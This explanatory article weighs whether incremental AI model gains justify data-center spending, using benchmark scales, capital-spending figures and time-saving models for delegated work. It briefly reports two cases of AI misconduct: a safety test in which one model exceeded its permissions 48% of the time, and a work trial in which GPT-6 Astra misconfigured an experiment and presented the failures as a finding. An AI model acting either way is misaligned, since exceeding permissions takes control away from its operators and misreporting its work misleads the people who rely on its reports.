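# Whether Incremental AI Model Improvements Justify the Investment in Them

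## What is being spent, and what would it mean for better models to justify it?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind make large AI models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text and other data to answer questions, write code, draft documents and carry out tasks on a computer. They sell access by subscription or by usage, and every few months each releases a new version that does somewhat better on standard tests than the last. The computing behind these models costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Investors, economists and AI researchers disagree about whether the improvements are worth that money, partly because they mean different things by "improvement", "spending" and "worth it".

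### Releases, benchmarks and one common scale

A company releases a model when it makes it available to customers, either in its own app or through a connection that other companies' software can use. It usually announces the release with many test results. OpenAI, for instance, presented GPT-6 Astra as an advance in the speed, accuracy and safety of computer use, in which the model operates ordinary software to fill in online forms, update customer records or organize a calendar. OpenAI also gave models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would exceed their permissions. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra.

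Many of the results in such announcements come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. For example, researchers might give two models the same few hundred programming problems and count how many of the resulting programs work. Once the best models get nearly everything right, their scores cluster just below 100% and the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them, a problem known as saturation. Researchers then write a harder benchmark, on which older models may score close to zero. As a result, comparing a 2023 model with a 2026 model on any single benchmark can be nearly meaningless.

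Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the progress and the costs of AI, gets around this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which merges 41 benchmarks into one scale. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. Many AI models have taken overlapping sets of benchmarks, and the overlaps make it possible to estimate two things together: how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is. Epoch AI worked the approach out with researchers at Google DeepMind, which also funded the work, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). In the current version, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, each model has a capability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, and the model's expected score on the benchmark is

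expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score climbs around that point, so the same improvement in capability can look much larger on one benchmark than on another. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. A 13-point gain centered on that difficulty would raise a model's WeirdML score only from about 37% to about 63%.

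The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI pins the scale at two places, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and a score means something only next to another score. Since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared (models that work through a problem at length before they answer), the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. Models without that ability had improved by about 6 points a year. The same data give the record at each date, with a range that has a 90% chance of holding the true value:

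| Model | Release | ECI | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 | 153.7–159.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

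From December 2025 to June 2026, the record rose four times, by about one to three points each time. The ranges for the first and last of the five record-holding models do not overlap. Each new range does overlap the one before it, however, so a skeptic looking at any single release can fairly wonder whether much has changed.

Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported on November 11, 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra and ahead of the earlier trend. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) places OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra alongside Fable 5.2 at the top. These scores are not exactly comparable with those in the table, because Epoch AI changed its statistical method on November 4 (*Our latest work*).

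An overall score also hides differences between fields. When GPT-6 Astra first took the lead with an overall score of 166, it set a record of 170 in mathematics, but Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put it at 164 for software, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. By this measure, a programmer who switched from Fable to Astra would have moved to a slightly weaker tool. Epoch AI cautions that developers can inflate a model's score by tuning it to particular benchmarks. It also cautions that even if equal gains on the index are equal gains in capability, they need not bring equal gains in the things people care about. When the index launched, for example, a gain of 5 points went roughly with a doubling of the length of task a model could complete, measured by how long the task takes a person.

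Two terms help in judging what such gains are worth. An incremental gain is an improvement in how well, fast, cheaply or reliably a model does tasks that earlier models could already do in part. Suppose a shop owner has a model draft replies to customers' emails. With the old model she has to correct three drafts in ten, and with the new one she corrects one in ten. An unlocked task is one that people can usefully hand to the new model but could not usefully hand to earlier ones. The same owner might now let the model handle a refund from start to finish, reading the complaint, checking the order, returning the money and updating the stock list, because the old model made mistakes too often for her to allow it. (A model that uses tools to work through many steps like this is called an agent.) Both changes could come from the same fall in the error rate, so whether an improvement is an incremental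 gain or unlocks a task depends on the user and the task as well as on the model.

### The money

The AI build-out is usually measured by capital spending, the money spent on long-lived assets, here mostly data centers and the chips inside them. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Amazon expects to spend $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet (Google's parent company) up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together that is up to $740 billion. Tom's Hardware put the four companies' 2025 total at about $410 billion. The 2026 plans have grown since February, when they totaled around $630 billion, according to *Big Tech’s $630 billion AI spree now rivals Sweden’s economy, unsettling investors* (Angelo, 2026).

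SpaceX, which now includes the AI company xAI, adds as much as $88 billion. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that all of these five companies except Microsoft had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, meaning they spent more on buildings, equipment and similar assets than their operations brought in. Microsoft's free cash flow is not far above zero. Its operations generated almost $183 billion in its latest fiscal year.

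Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending, according to a Bloomberg count that *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes. About $1.3 trillion is for leases that have yet to begin, and $1.9 trillion is for other orders. Alphabet alone accounts for more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times its level a year earlier. The total is rough because the companies report these obligations differently and it mixes short-term orders with leases of up to 30 years.

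Some of this money has nothing to do with AI. Amazon's capital spending also pays for warehouses, and Stanciuc notes that the commitments include hardware at Meta and content deals at Alphabet and Amazon. The AI money doesn't all go toward better models either. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out that some of it secures leases and power contracts for later years or maintains existing systems, and Epoch AI judges that most of the world's AI computing power probably does not go to the companies that make the most capable models. Dividing $740 billion by a year's rise in the ECI would therefore badly overstate the cost of each point gained.

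There are three kinds of cost, and the first is building data centers. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical site that draws one gigawatt of power, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, costs $38 billion up front and then $0.9 billion a year to operate. Nearly all the money is therefore spent before the site has any customers.

Training costs cover making a model, including the experiments that lead up to the final version. A developer pays them once per model, however many people use it. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests, and it costs money for each use. A better model can raise the inference bill by needing more calculation for each answer or by attracting more use. Axios describes this growth in use across the industry, where the cost of a given amount of computing is falling fast but usage is growing faster, so the total bill keeps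 rising.

Developers' published totals usually combine training and inference. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for 2026, which Epoch AI puts at roughly three times its 2025 budget. Adding these sums to the $740 billion would count some spending twice, because both companies rent much of their computing from the large cloud providers. A good part of what they spend is the return that Amazon, Microsoft or Alphabet hopes to earn on buildings and chips it has already paid for.

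### Three meanings of "justify"

Spending on better models can be justified in at least three senses. The builder may earn its money back with a reasonable profit, the buyer may get more out of the model than it pays, or society may gain more than it gives up, counting everyone the spending affects. Spending can be justified in one sense but not another, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a company spends $100 million more on a new model over its lifetime than it would have spent on keeping the old one running. A million customers switch to the new model, which is worth $140 more to each of them than the old one. Because a rival sells something nearly as good, the company can raise its price by only $80. It takes in an extra $80 million and so loses $20 million on the investment. The customers pay $80 million more for $140 million of added benefit, so they gain $60 million in consumer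 surplus, which is the value of a product to its users beyond what they pay for it. Although the company loses money, society gains a net $40 million, because it uses $100 million of resources to get $140 million of benefit.

The investment can also fail to be justified in the third sense. If pollution from the power plants that supply the data center does $50 million of damage, society ends up $10 million worse off, even though the customers are still $60 million ahead. Harm can also spread through financial markets. Aleksandar Tomic, an economist at Boston College, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that heavy borrowing by technology companies could raise the cost of capital for other businesses, and that a slump among technology companies could spread to the wider economy.

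Data centers could quite plausibly lose money for their builders while benefiting the buyers of computing, because most of their cost is upfront. Once an owner has spent $38 billion on a data center that costs $0.9 billion a year to operate, selling computing at almost any price above the operating cost is better than leaving chips idle. If customers are scarce, buyers can therefore pay less than the owner had planned to charge.

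The right comparison is between the new model and the old one, so the $140 in the example is the value the new model adds over the old model, not over having no AI. AI as a whole may be enormously useful even if its latest improvement is worth little. Likewise, much of the capital spending would go ahead even if models stopped improving, to serve more people with existing models.

### The two claims

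Skeptics of the spending argue that each further gain costs more and brings less. An older report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimated this effect for AI-written computer programs. Raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of programs that passed their tests from about 65% to about 75%. On the same trend, a billion-dollar model would reach only about 80%, and a trillion-dollar model 90%. The best actual results had already passed those levels because people found better ways to use existing models, which skeptics see as another reason to doubt that progress depends on more spending. They also argue that most customers will not pay much extra for a model that is slightly better at the same tasks, especially when a cheaper one is nearly as good, so revenue will not cover the cost of the data centers.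 Stanciuc reports that the research firm Gartner has warned that much of the spending may never pay off.

Those who defend the spending argue that a small rise in a score can be worth a great deal. CSET acknowledged that even shrinking gains might continue to justify rising costs, and that a relatively small improvement might "unlock" a valuable ability. The work of a model that makes fewer mistakes needs less checking, and even a few minutes saved per user would add up across hundreds of millions of users. Small steps also accumulate, as when the ECI rose from 150 to 174 in fifteen months. Defenders also point to demand. Axios reported in April 2026 that even record capital spending was not buying enough computing power to meet it. The companies are also spending partly for later models. Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, told analysts in October that the company expected to "continue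 investing aggressively" in both its core business and its newer AI projects, as quoted by Stanciuc.

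## How can a better model be worth more if it does nothing new?

Much of the cost of using a model for a real task is the user's own time. They explain the task, wait for the result, check it, and do the work themselves if the result is no good. A new model that handles the same kinds of task as the old one can still reduce the time spent on each of these steps. How much time it saves depends on the task.

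### Handing over an hour's work

Suppose an analyst can write a report by hand in 60 minutes. Explaining the report to a model takes her 5 minutes and checking the draft takes 10. She uses a good draft as it is. She throws a bad one away and writes the report herself. To keep things simple, assume that she gets on with other work while the model runs and never mistakes a bad draft for a good one. If the model succeeds with probability p, delegating the report takes her on average

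expected minutes = 5 + 10 + (1 − p) × 60

She spends the 15 minutes whether or not the model succeeds, and each success saves her 60 minutes of writing. Delegating therefore saves time only if p, the share of attempts the model gets right, is above the break-even success rate of 15/60, or 25%.

| Model's success rate | Minutes if she delegates | Minutes if she picks the quicker way | Reports in eight hours |
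|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69 | 60 | 8 |
| 20% | 63 | 60 | 8 |
| 65% | 36 | 36 | 13.3 |
| 75% | 30 | 30 | 16 |
| 85% | 24 | 24 | 20 |
| 95% | 18 | 18 | 26.7 |

A rise from 10% to 20% is worth nothing to her, because she writes the reports by hand either way. Above 25%, every ten points save her six minutes per report. Going from 65% to 75% cuts the time per report from 36 minutes to 30, which raises her daily output by a fifth. Going from 85% to 95% cuts it from 24 minutes to 18, which raises her output by a third.

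OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applied the same equation to professional work. Experts compared each model's output with a human professional's on 220 tasks from 44 occupations, without knowing which was which. A professional needed 404 minutes per task on average, and reviewing a model's attempt took 109, so the break-even rate was about 27%. Graders preferred GPT-4o's work 12.5% of the time, so using it would have increased the average time to about 464 minutes. The later o4-mini won 29.1% of its comparisons and would have saved about 2% of the time. GPT-5 won 39% and would have reduced the average to about 360 minutes. Delegating to GPT-5 was thus 104 minutes quicker than delegating to GPT-4o, but 60 of those minutes only offset the time GPT-4o would have added compared with working by hand.

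These results depend on what happens after a failure. If the analyst asks the model again instead of writing the report herself, and every attempt has the same chance p of success, she needs 15/p minutes on average. The break-even rate is still 25%, but improvements save less time as the success rate rises. Going from 65% to 75% saves about three minutes, and going from 85% to 95% saves less than two. If a bad draft still saves her half the writing, a failure adds only 30 minutes, and delegating saves time even if every draft is bad. In that case, raising the success rate by ten points saves three minutes instead of six.

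Retrying is common with images, where a person can see at a glance whether an edit has worked. *HYPE-EDIT-1* (2026), a benchmark for image editing, includes the cost of a reviewer's time in every attempt: 20 seconds at $50 an hour, or about 28 cents. At that rate, a free model that succeeds half the time costs 56 cents per usable image. A better model that costs 10 cents per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time is cheaper overall, at 47 cents per usable image.

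### Asking, waiting and quality

A better model may also need less explanation. If the analyst can write her request in two minutes instead of five and get the same success rate, she saves three minutes on every report, as much as a five-point rise in the success rate would save her. Her break-even rate also falls, to 20%. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut their prompts to 42% of the original length, leaving out where to find data or how to approach the problem.

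Newer models reportedly need less of this. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi quotes guidance that Anthropic's Fable 5 is simpler to prompt and that prompts written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for it. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as better at filling in routine gaps and at asking a question when the answer could change the outcome. Neither source gives a figure for the time saved.

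A model can make fewer failed attempts before its user sees anything. On a software-engineering benchmark, according to Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026), Fable 5 needed 3.8 rounds of edits where its predecessor Opus 4.8 needed 6.0. The model does that redoing itself, so the user mainly saves waiting time and perhaps usage charges. Waiting costs little if there is other work to do, and a lot if a deadline is close or a colleague is standing by. OpenAI evidently expects some customers to care, since it offers up to double the speed from GPT-6 Astra at double the price. (The price of an attempt can fall as well: Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, gives a benchmark on which GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra at under a third of the cost.)

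Counting only the time saved leaves out quality. When experts looked again at the GPT-5 outputs that had lost to a human's, they most often rated them "acceptable but subpar", so a later model could improve much of the work that people could already use. Better quality can be worth more than the time saved. Suppose the analyst's report is a bid for a contract that would bring in $50,000 of profit. A draft that raises the chance of winning by one percentage point is worth $500, which is probably more than an hour of her time.

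Small time savings also add up across users. An extra $1 billion of training cost, spread over 100 million users, comes to $10 each. If users value their time at $30 an hour, the new model has to save each of them 20 minutes over its lifetime to cover that cost. This estimate leaves out the cost of inference and assumes that 20 minutes saved in scattered moments is worth as much as 20 minutes saved all at once.

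### When checking can stop

At a 95% success rate the analyst spends 18 minutes on a report, and ten of them go on checking. If she stops checking, she spends only the five minutes it takes to ask, but one report in 20 goes out wrong. Say that a wrong report costs D minutes to put right later. Skipping the check is then worthwhile if

D < 60 + 10 / (1 − p)

The limit is 127 minutes at a success rate of 85%, 260 minutes at 95% and 1,060 minutes at 99%. If a wrong report takes up four hours of her time, she should keep checking until the model reaches about 94.4% and then stop. Each extra percentage point of success saves her 36 seconds per report below that rate and 2.4 minutes above it, because each avoided error then saves her four hours of trouble instead of one hour of rewriting. Going from 95% to 99% would save her 2.4 minutes per report if she still checked, and 9.6 minutes if she didn't.

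In practice, people can choose how thoroughly to check. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search in which the chance of having missed an error shrinks steadily with time spent looking. In his main example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and missing it loses the user ten hours. A sensible user then checks for about 12 minutes when 10% of drafts contain an error, for less than a minute when 1% do, and not at all below about 0.85%. Each tenfold fall in the error rate saves the same 11.5 minutes, as long as the user is still checking. If missed errors are harmful enough, a rise in accuracy from 99% to 99.9% therefore saves as much checking as a rise from 90% to 99%, although it would be barely visible on a benchmark chart.

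The same model implies that a sensible user checks drafts less as they improve, by just enough that about 0.85% of the finished work still contains an error. Until the user stops checking altogether, a better AI model makes the work faster but no more accurate.

The user also has to know the error rate, and a benchmark score on other people's tasks doesn't supply it. In Lijo's example, a user would have to check 352 drafts in a row and find no errors to be 95% confident that checking is no longer worthwhile. Someone who stops checking too early works faster but lets more errors through. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that checked financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. The reviewer caught every wrong figure when he gave it the true rate. When he told it the rate was 3%, it made no checks on most briefs, and wrong figures got through in 22.5% of them.

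*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models workers who choose how much effort to put into each project they share with an AI. If they judge the AI accurately, a better one always raises their total output. If they overrate it, a better AI lowers their output within some range, because they withdraw more effort than the improvement makes up for. Workers who underrate the AI still gain, but more slowly. So the value of an incremental gain depends partly on whether users notice it and judge its size correctly.

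### Long tasks

Many tasks succeed only if every step does. If a task has 20 steps that each succeed 95% of the time, and the steps fail independently, the whole task succeeds 36% of the time (0.95^20). At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. The next table assumes that the analyst's one-hour report consists of 20 such steps.

| Success per step | Success on all 20 steps | Minutes if she delegates |
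|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 68 |
| 93% | 23% | 61 |
| 95% | 36% | 53 |
| 97% | 54% | 42 |
| 99% | 82% | 26 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 16 |

An improvement from 93% to 95% on each step is small, but it takes the model past break-even on the report as a whole, and the analyst starts to delegate work that she used to do by hand. Incremental gains can therefore also unlock tasks, by making them worth delegating. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) mentions that researchers at Epoch AI partly automated one of their own chart-making tasks once a model could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try.

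*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) argues against reading too much into flattening scores on short tasks by considering how long a task a model can complete at a given success rate. A model that gets 95% of steps right has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 13 steps, while one that gets 99% right has the same chance of finishing a task of about 69. The calculation assumes that steps fail independently, that accuracy stays constant, and that the model never corrects its own mistakes. Self-correction would especially help the weaker model, which would narrow the gap.

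People usually need a model to succeed more than half the time, which limits them to handing over shorter tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation group METR, found that the tasks models could do 80% of the time were four to six times shorter than those they could do 50% of the time. If models failed at a constant rate throughout a task, the tasks would be only about three times shorter. Those models are old now, but the gap shows why a model that can sometimes do a long task may still be of little use for it.

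A person who uses AI for several steps can also choose which steps to check. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a firm that can let AI run through several steps in a row and have a worker check only the last. If the result is wrong, the AI starts the run again and the worker checks again. One example in the paper has two steps, with times that have no units and are treated here as minutes. The first step is hard for AI and takes 6 minutes by hand. The second is easier for AI and takes 8 minutes by hand, or 4 minutes to ask AI for and check. AI quality, which runs from 0 to 1, equals the success rate on the easier step. The success rate on the hard step is quality to the power of 11.

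When AI quality is below 0.5, the firm does everything by hand in 14 minutes, so improvements within that range are worth nothing to it. From 0.5 to about 0.92, it uses AI for the easier step only. The total time falls to a little over 10 minutes, with each further improvement saving less than the one before. At about 0.92, it becomes worthwhile to let AI do both steps with a single check at the end. The total time then drops quickly, to about 7.4 minutes at 0.95 and 4 minutes at 1, so the last 0.08 of quality saves more time than the previous 0.42.

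Demirer and colleagues also found some support for this in records of how people use AI. The steps that AI carries out are next to each other in a workflow far more often than they would be by chance. This fits their explanation, but it doesn't show how much firms gain when a better model lets them combine steps.

### The OSWorld 2.0 comparison

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra seems to contain a real case of the analyst's problem. On OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% in about 40 minutes per task, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% in about 75. The new model scored higher and was nearly twice as fast on the same tasks. Neither score is a success rate, though, so 0.657 and 0.726 cannot serve as values of p in the equation.

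*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) builds the benchmark from 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, to file an expense claim, the model has to find the right amount among untidy receipts, use an old reimbursement website, and respond to an email that arrives halfway through. Each task has about 27 checkpoints. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints passed, with some counting more than others. The stricter measure, which Epoch AI uses in its chart, is the share of tasks on which a model passes every checkpoint. The best model in the original paper, Claude Opus 4.8, had a partial score of 54.8% but fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks.

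OpenAI's two figures are partial scores on only the tasks that work without internet access (82 of the 108, according to *RSIAgent* (2026), which used the same set), and the times come from a simulation. Steel.dev, which collects published results, lists a separate test in which GPT-5.6 Sol had a partial score of 62.7% and fully completed 27.3% of tasks. Steel.dev lists no full-completion figure for GPT-6 Astra, and partial scores are a poor guide to full completion. An agent from the company Simular had a partial score of 73.0% and fully completed 28.3% of tasks, while Claude Opus 5, tested by another company, had a lower partial score of 68.3% but fully completed 31.4%.

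Speed may matter more than the score here. Suppose a task takes 96 minutes by hand, asking a model to do it and checking the result takes 15 minutes, and both models fully complete 27.3% of such tasks. If the user can ignore the model while it runs, delegating takes about 85 minutes on average with either one. If the user has to spend a quarter of the running time supervising, delegating takes about 104 minutes with GPT-5.6 Sol and 95 with GPT-6 Astra. Only the faster model is then slightly quicker than doing the task by hand, even though both complete the same share of tasks. Each additional percentage point of full completion would save about another minute.

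Partial scores matter to a user who can pick up where the model left off. The share of checkpoint credit still missing fell by a fifth, from 34.3% to 27.4%. But the user first has to find out what is missing. XLANG Lab and collaborators found that agents dropped stated constraints, overlooked information that arrived during the task and guessed when they should have asked. These mistakes can be hard to spot in work that looks finished.

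The two kinds of score also show that the steps in real tasks are far from independent. If Claude Opus 4.8 had passed each of 27 checkpoints independently 54.8% of the time, it would have completed about one task in ten million, but it completed one in five. Its failures must have been bunched, with many in some tasks and none in others. When failures bunch like this, the table for the 20-step report understates how often a weaker model finishes a long task, and so overstates how much a small gain per step is worth.

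### Where a better model adds nothing

Skeptics can reply that models already do many everyday tasks well enough, such as polishing an email or summarizing a page, and that nobody gains from doing them slightly better. The equation supports them for these tasks, because a higher success rate can save at most (1 − p) × H, where H is the time the task takes by hand. If the analyst's model already succeeds 99% of the time, a perfect model would save her 36 seconds out of nearly 16 minutes. For an email that takes two minutes to write, going from 95% to 100% would save six seconds.

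The user still has to spend time asking, waiting and checking, which limits the benefit. Using the GDPval figures, Lijo calculates that a professional who reviews every output could work at most about 3.6 times as fast with GPT-5 as without it, even if every output were perfect. A user near that limit can still gain from a model that is quicker or cheaper, or that needs less checking, but would gain little from a higher success rate.

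The objection is weaker when the easy task is one step of a long one. An error rate of one in 100 hardly matters to someone who asks a single question. But if a task has 100 steps that must all be right, and errors are independent, 99% accuracy per step gives a 37% chance of success and 99.9% gives 90%. The improvement helps only people who have such long tasks, not someone who just wants an email polished.

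## Do higher benchmark scores mean more usable work?

The analyst counts a draft as a success if she would use it as it is, while a benchmark score reflects only what its scoring rule can detect, such as whether a program passes a set of tests. If the two measures always rose together, a buyer could put a benchmark score directly into the delegation equation and calculate what an upgrade is worth. Several groups have checked whether the two rise together, mostly by showing models' work to the kind of people who would have to accept it or pay for it.

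### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, consists of 500 real issues (mostly bug reports) from 12 open-source software projects. The model reads an issue and writes a patch (a change to the project's code), and automated tests then check the result. In a real project, a patch that passed the tests would also need approval from a maintainer, one of the programmers who decide what goes into the shared code. A maintainer may send back a working patch because it is hard to read, ignores the project's conventions or breaks something else.

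In March 2026, METR published a study that added this step. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches much as they would in their normal work. They said whether they would accept each patch and, if not, why. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 and covered 95 of the 500 issues. METR did not tell the maintainers where any patch came from.

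Reviewers differ in taste, so some rejections reflect the reviewer more than the patch. To adjust for this, METR mixed in 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them this time. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with an acceptance rate of 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, acceptance was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated score. The standard error was 2.7 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The gap was similar when METR also counted patches that a maintainer judged to be more than 80% of the way to acceptable.

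A gap of this size can reverse the decision to delegate. Suppose delegating saves a programmer time only if more than 50% of the patches succeed. A benchmark score of 60% suggests that she should hand the work over, but if her project would accept only 36% of the patches and she has to start again on the rest, she loses time.

If the gap between the benchmark score and the acceptance rate stayed constant, benchmarks would still measure the value of an upgrade, because both would rise by the same amount. METR found that acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score, but with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR left out GPT-5, the only model in the sample that had not held the record at its release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, one of the three projects, acceptance rose faster than the automated score. The study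 provides strong evidence that the benchmark overstated how much finished work the models produced, but only weak evidence that it overstated their progress.

A benchmark score can overstate or understate how much an upgrade improves the usability of a model's work. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the number of patches that passed the tests rose from 51 to 60, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more of them. On many issues where the older model had failed the tests, the newer one produced a working patch whose main fault was poor code quality. The upgrade from Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality, and the number of patches that passed rose only from 60 to 63.

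Rival models with similar test scores can also differ in code quality. GPT-5 produced 61 patches that passed the tests, almost as many as Sonnet 4.5, but METR found its code quality substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models. METR also estimated the length of task that each model could complete half the time. Based on the automated tests, the estimates were 39 minutes for GPT-5 and 50 minutes for Sonnet 4.5, but based on the maintainers' decisions, they fell to 2 minutes and 8 minutes. METR warns that these estimates are unstable because the benchmark's tasks don't vary much in length, so the fourfold difference in the maintainer-based estimates is only a rough guide.

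The study has other limits. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human programmer would read the maintainer's comments and try again. METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the faults, and it does not claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The issues were old, and the maintainers lacked the automatic checks they normally use. However, METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favored the models. The newest model in the study, Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old, so the 24-point gap may be quite different for current models.

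A rejected patch may also save a good deal of time. In an earlier and smaller exercise, METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two large software projects. The model passed the human programmers' tests 38% of the time, but when METR's staff read 15 of its patches, they judged none ready to use. They estimated that the patches that had passed the tests needed about 26 minutes of repairs each, while the original programmers had spent an average of 78 minutes on a task. If those rough estimates are right, a patch that a maintainer would reject could still save about 52 minutes, minus the time it takes to write the request and find the faults.

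### Work to an employer's standard

Epoch AI has tried something similar with its own jobs. In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026), Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho described trying to get AI agents to do his work. The agents failed every task. In October, Epoch AI repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with 11 tasks from five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centers, and the design of research projects (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Six models each received a workspace, a Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would. They had one attempt at each task and no help.

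Epoch AI graded the results with a rubric, a list of the things it would require from an employee. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues stress that this doesn't mean 65% of the work was finished. The models may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones, and a manager would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for changes.

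A single missed requirement can make a report misleading, however good the rest of it is. When GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models, it set the limit on the length of their answers too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. Someone who accepted the report without checking the setup would have drawn a false conclusion.

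Epoch AI dropped the chart-making task that it now partly automates, which makes the remaining score look worse. Suppose a model meets every requirement on one of a test's 12 tasks and averages 65% on the other 11. Removing the finished task lowers its average from 68% to 65%. If testers keep removing tasks that models have mastered, the score could stay at 65% for years while the employer hands more and more work to models.

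In November, Epoch AI ran another round of tests on six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong reports that none met the employee standard. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index had meanwhile risen sharply. According to Mantell and Stewart, GPT-6 Astra scored 169 in October and Fable 5.1 scored 166. The newer models scored about 174, a gain of roughly five points for OpenAI's model and eight for Anthropic's, although Epoch AI's change of method makes the second figure less certain.

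| Model | ECI | Epoch AI's work tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 166 | 65% of requirements; below employee standard |
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 65% of requirements; below employee standard |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | Below employee standard |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | about 174 | Below employee standard |

A gain of five to eight points is about four to seven months' progress at the rate since September 2024, and it did not change the verdict. But "below standard" covers everything from 0% to just under 100%, so the work could still have improved a lot. The index's formula gives a rough idea of how much, if we suppose that Epoch AI's rubric behaved like one of the benchmarks in the index. Five more points of capability would raise a score of 65% to about 73% with the gentle slope of WeirdML, or to about 84% with the steep slope of ARC-AGI. Even eight points on the steep slope would raise it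 only to about 91%. An employee would then have far less to correct but would still have to check all of it.

The October results also include two models that scored three points apart on the index but performed equally well on the work tasks. With 11 tasks and one attempt each, the test is too small to rule out a modest difference.

### Work that a client would accept

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance jobs that clients paid for, such as product designs, floor plans, animations and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the AI succeeds only if its version is at least as good. When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

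The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the newest results, with GPT-5.5 at 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%. The newsletter Import AI (2026) dates the update to July 2026 and gives the last figure as 16.1%. Either way, the best rate rose more than sixfold in about nine months. The work still had obvious limits. One project called for a new 3D model of a client's engagement ring with a different stone. Fable 5's design was much better than those of earlier AI models, but the prongs holding the stone were crude, and a paying client would not have accepted the design.

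The rate moved quite differently from the capability index:

| Model | ECI | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 155.1 (Pro version) | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 161.7 (Pro version) | 6.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 15.8% |

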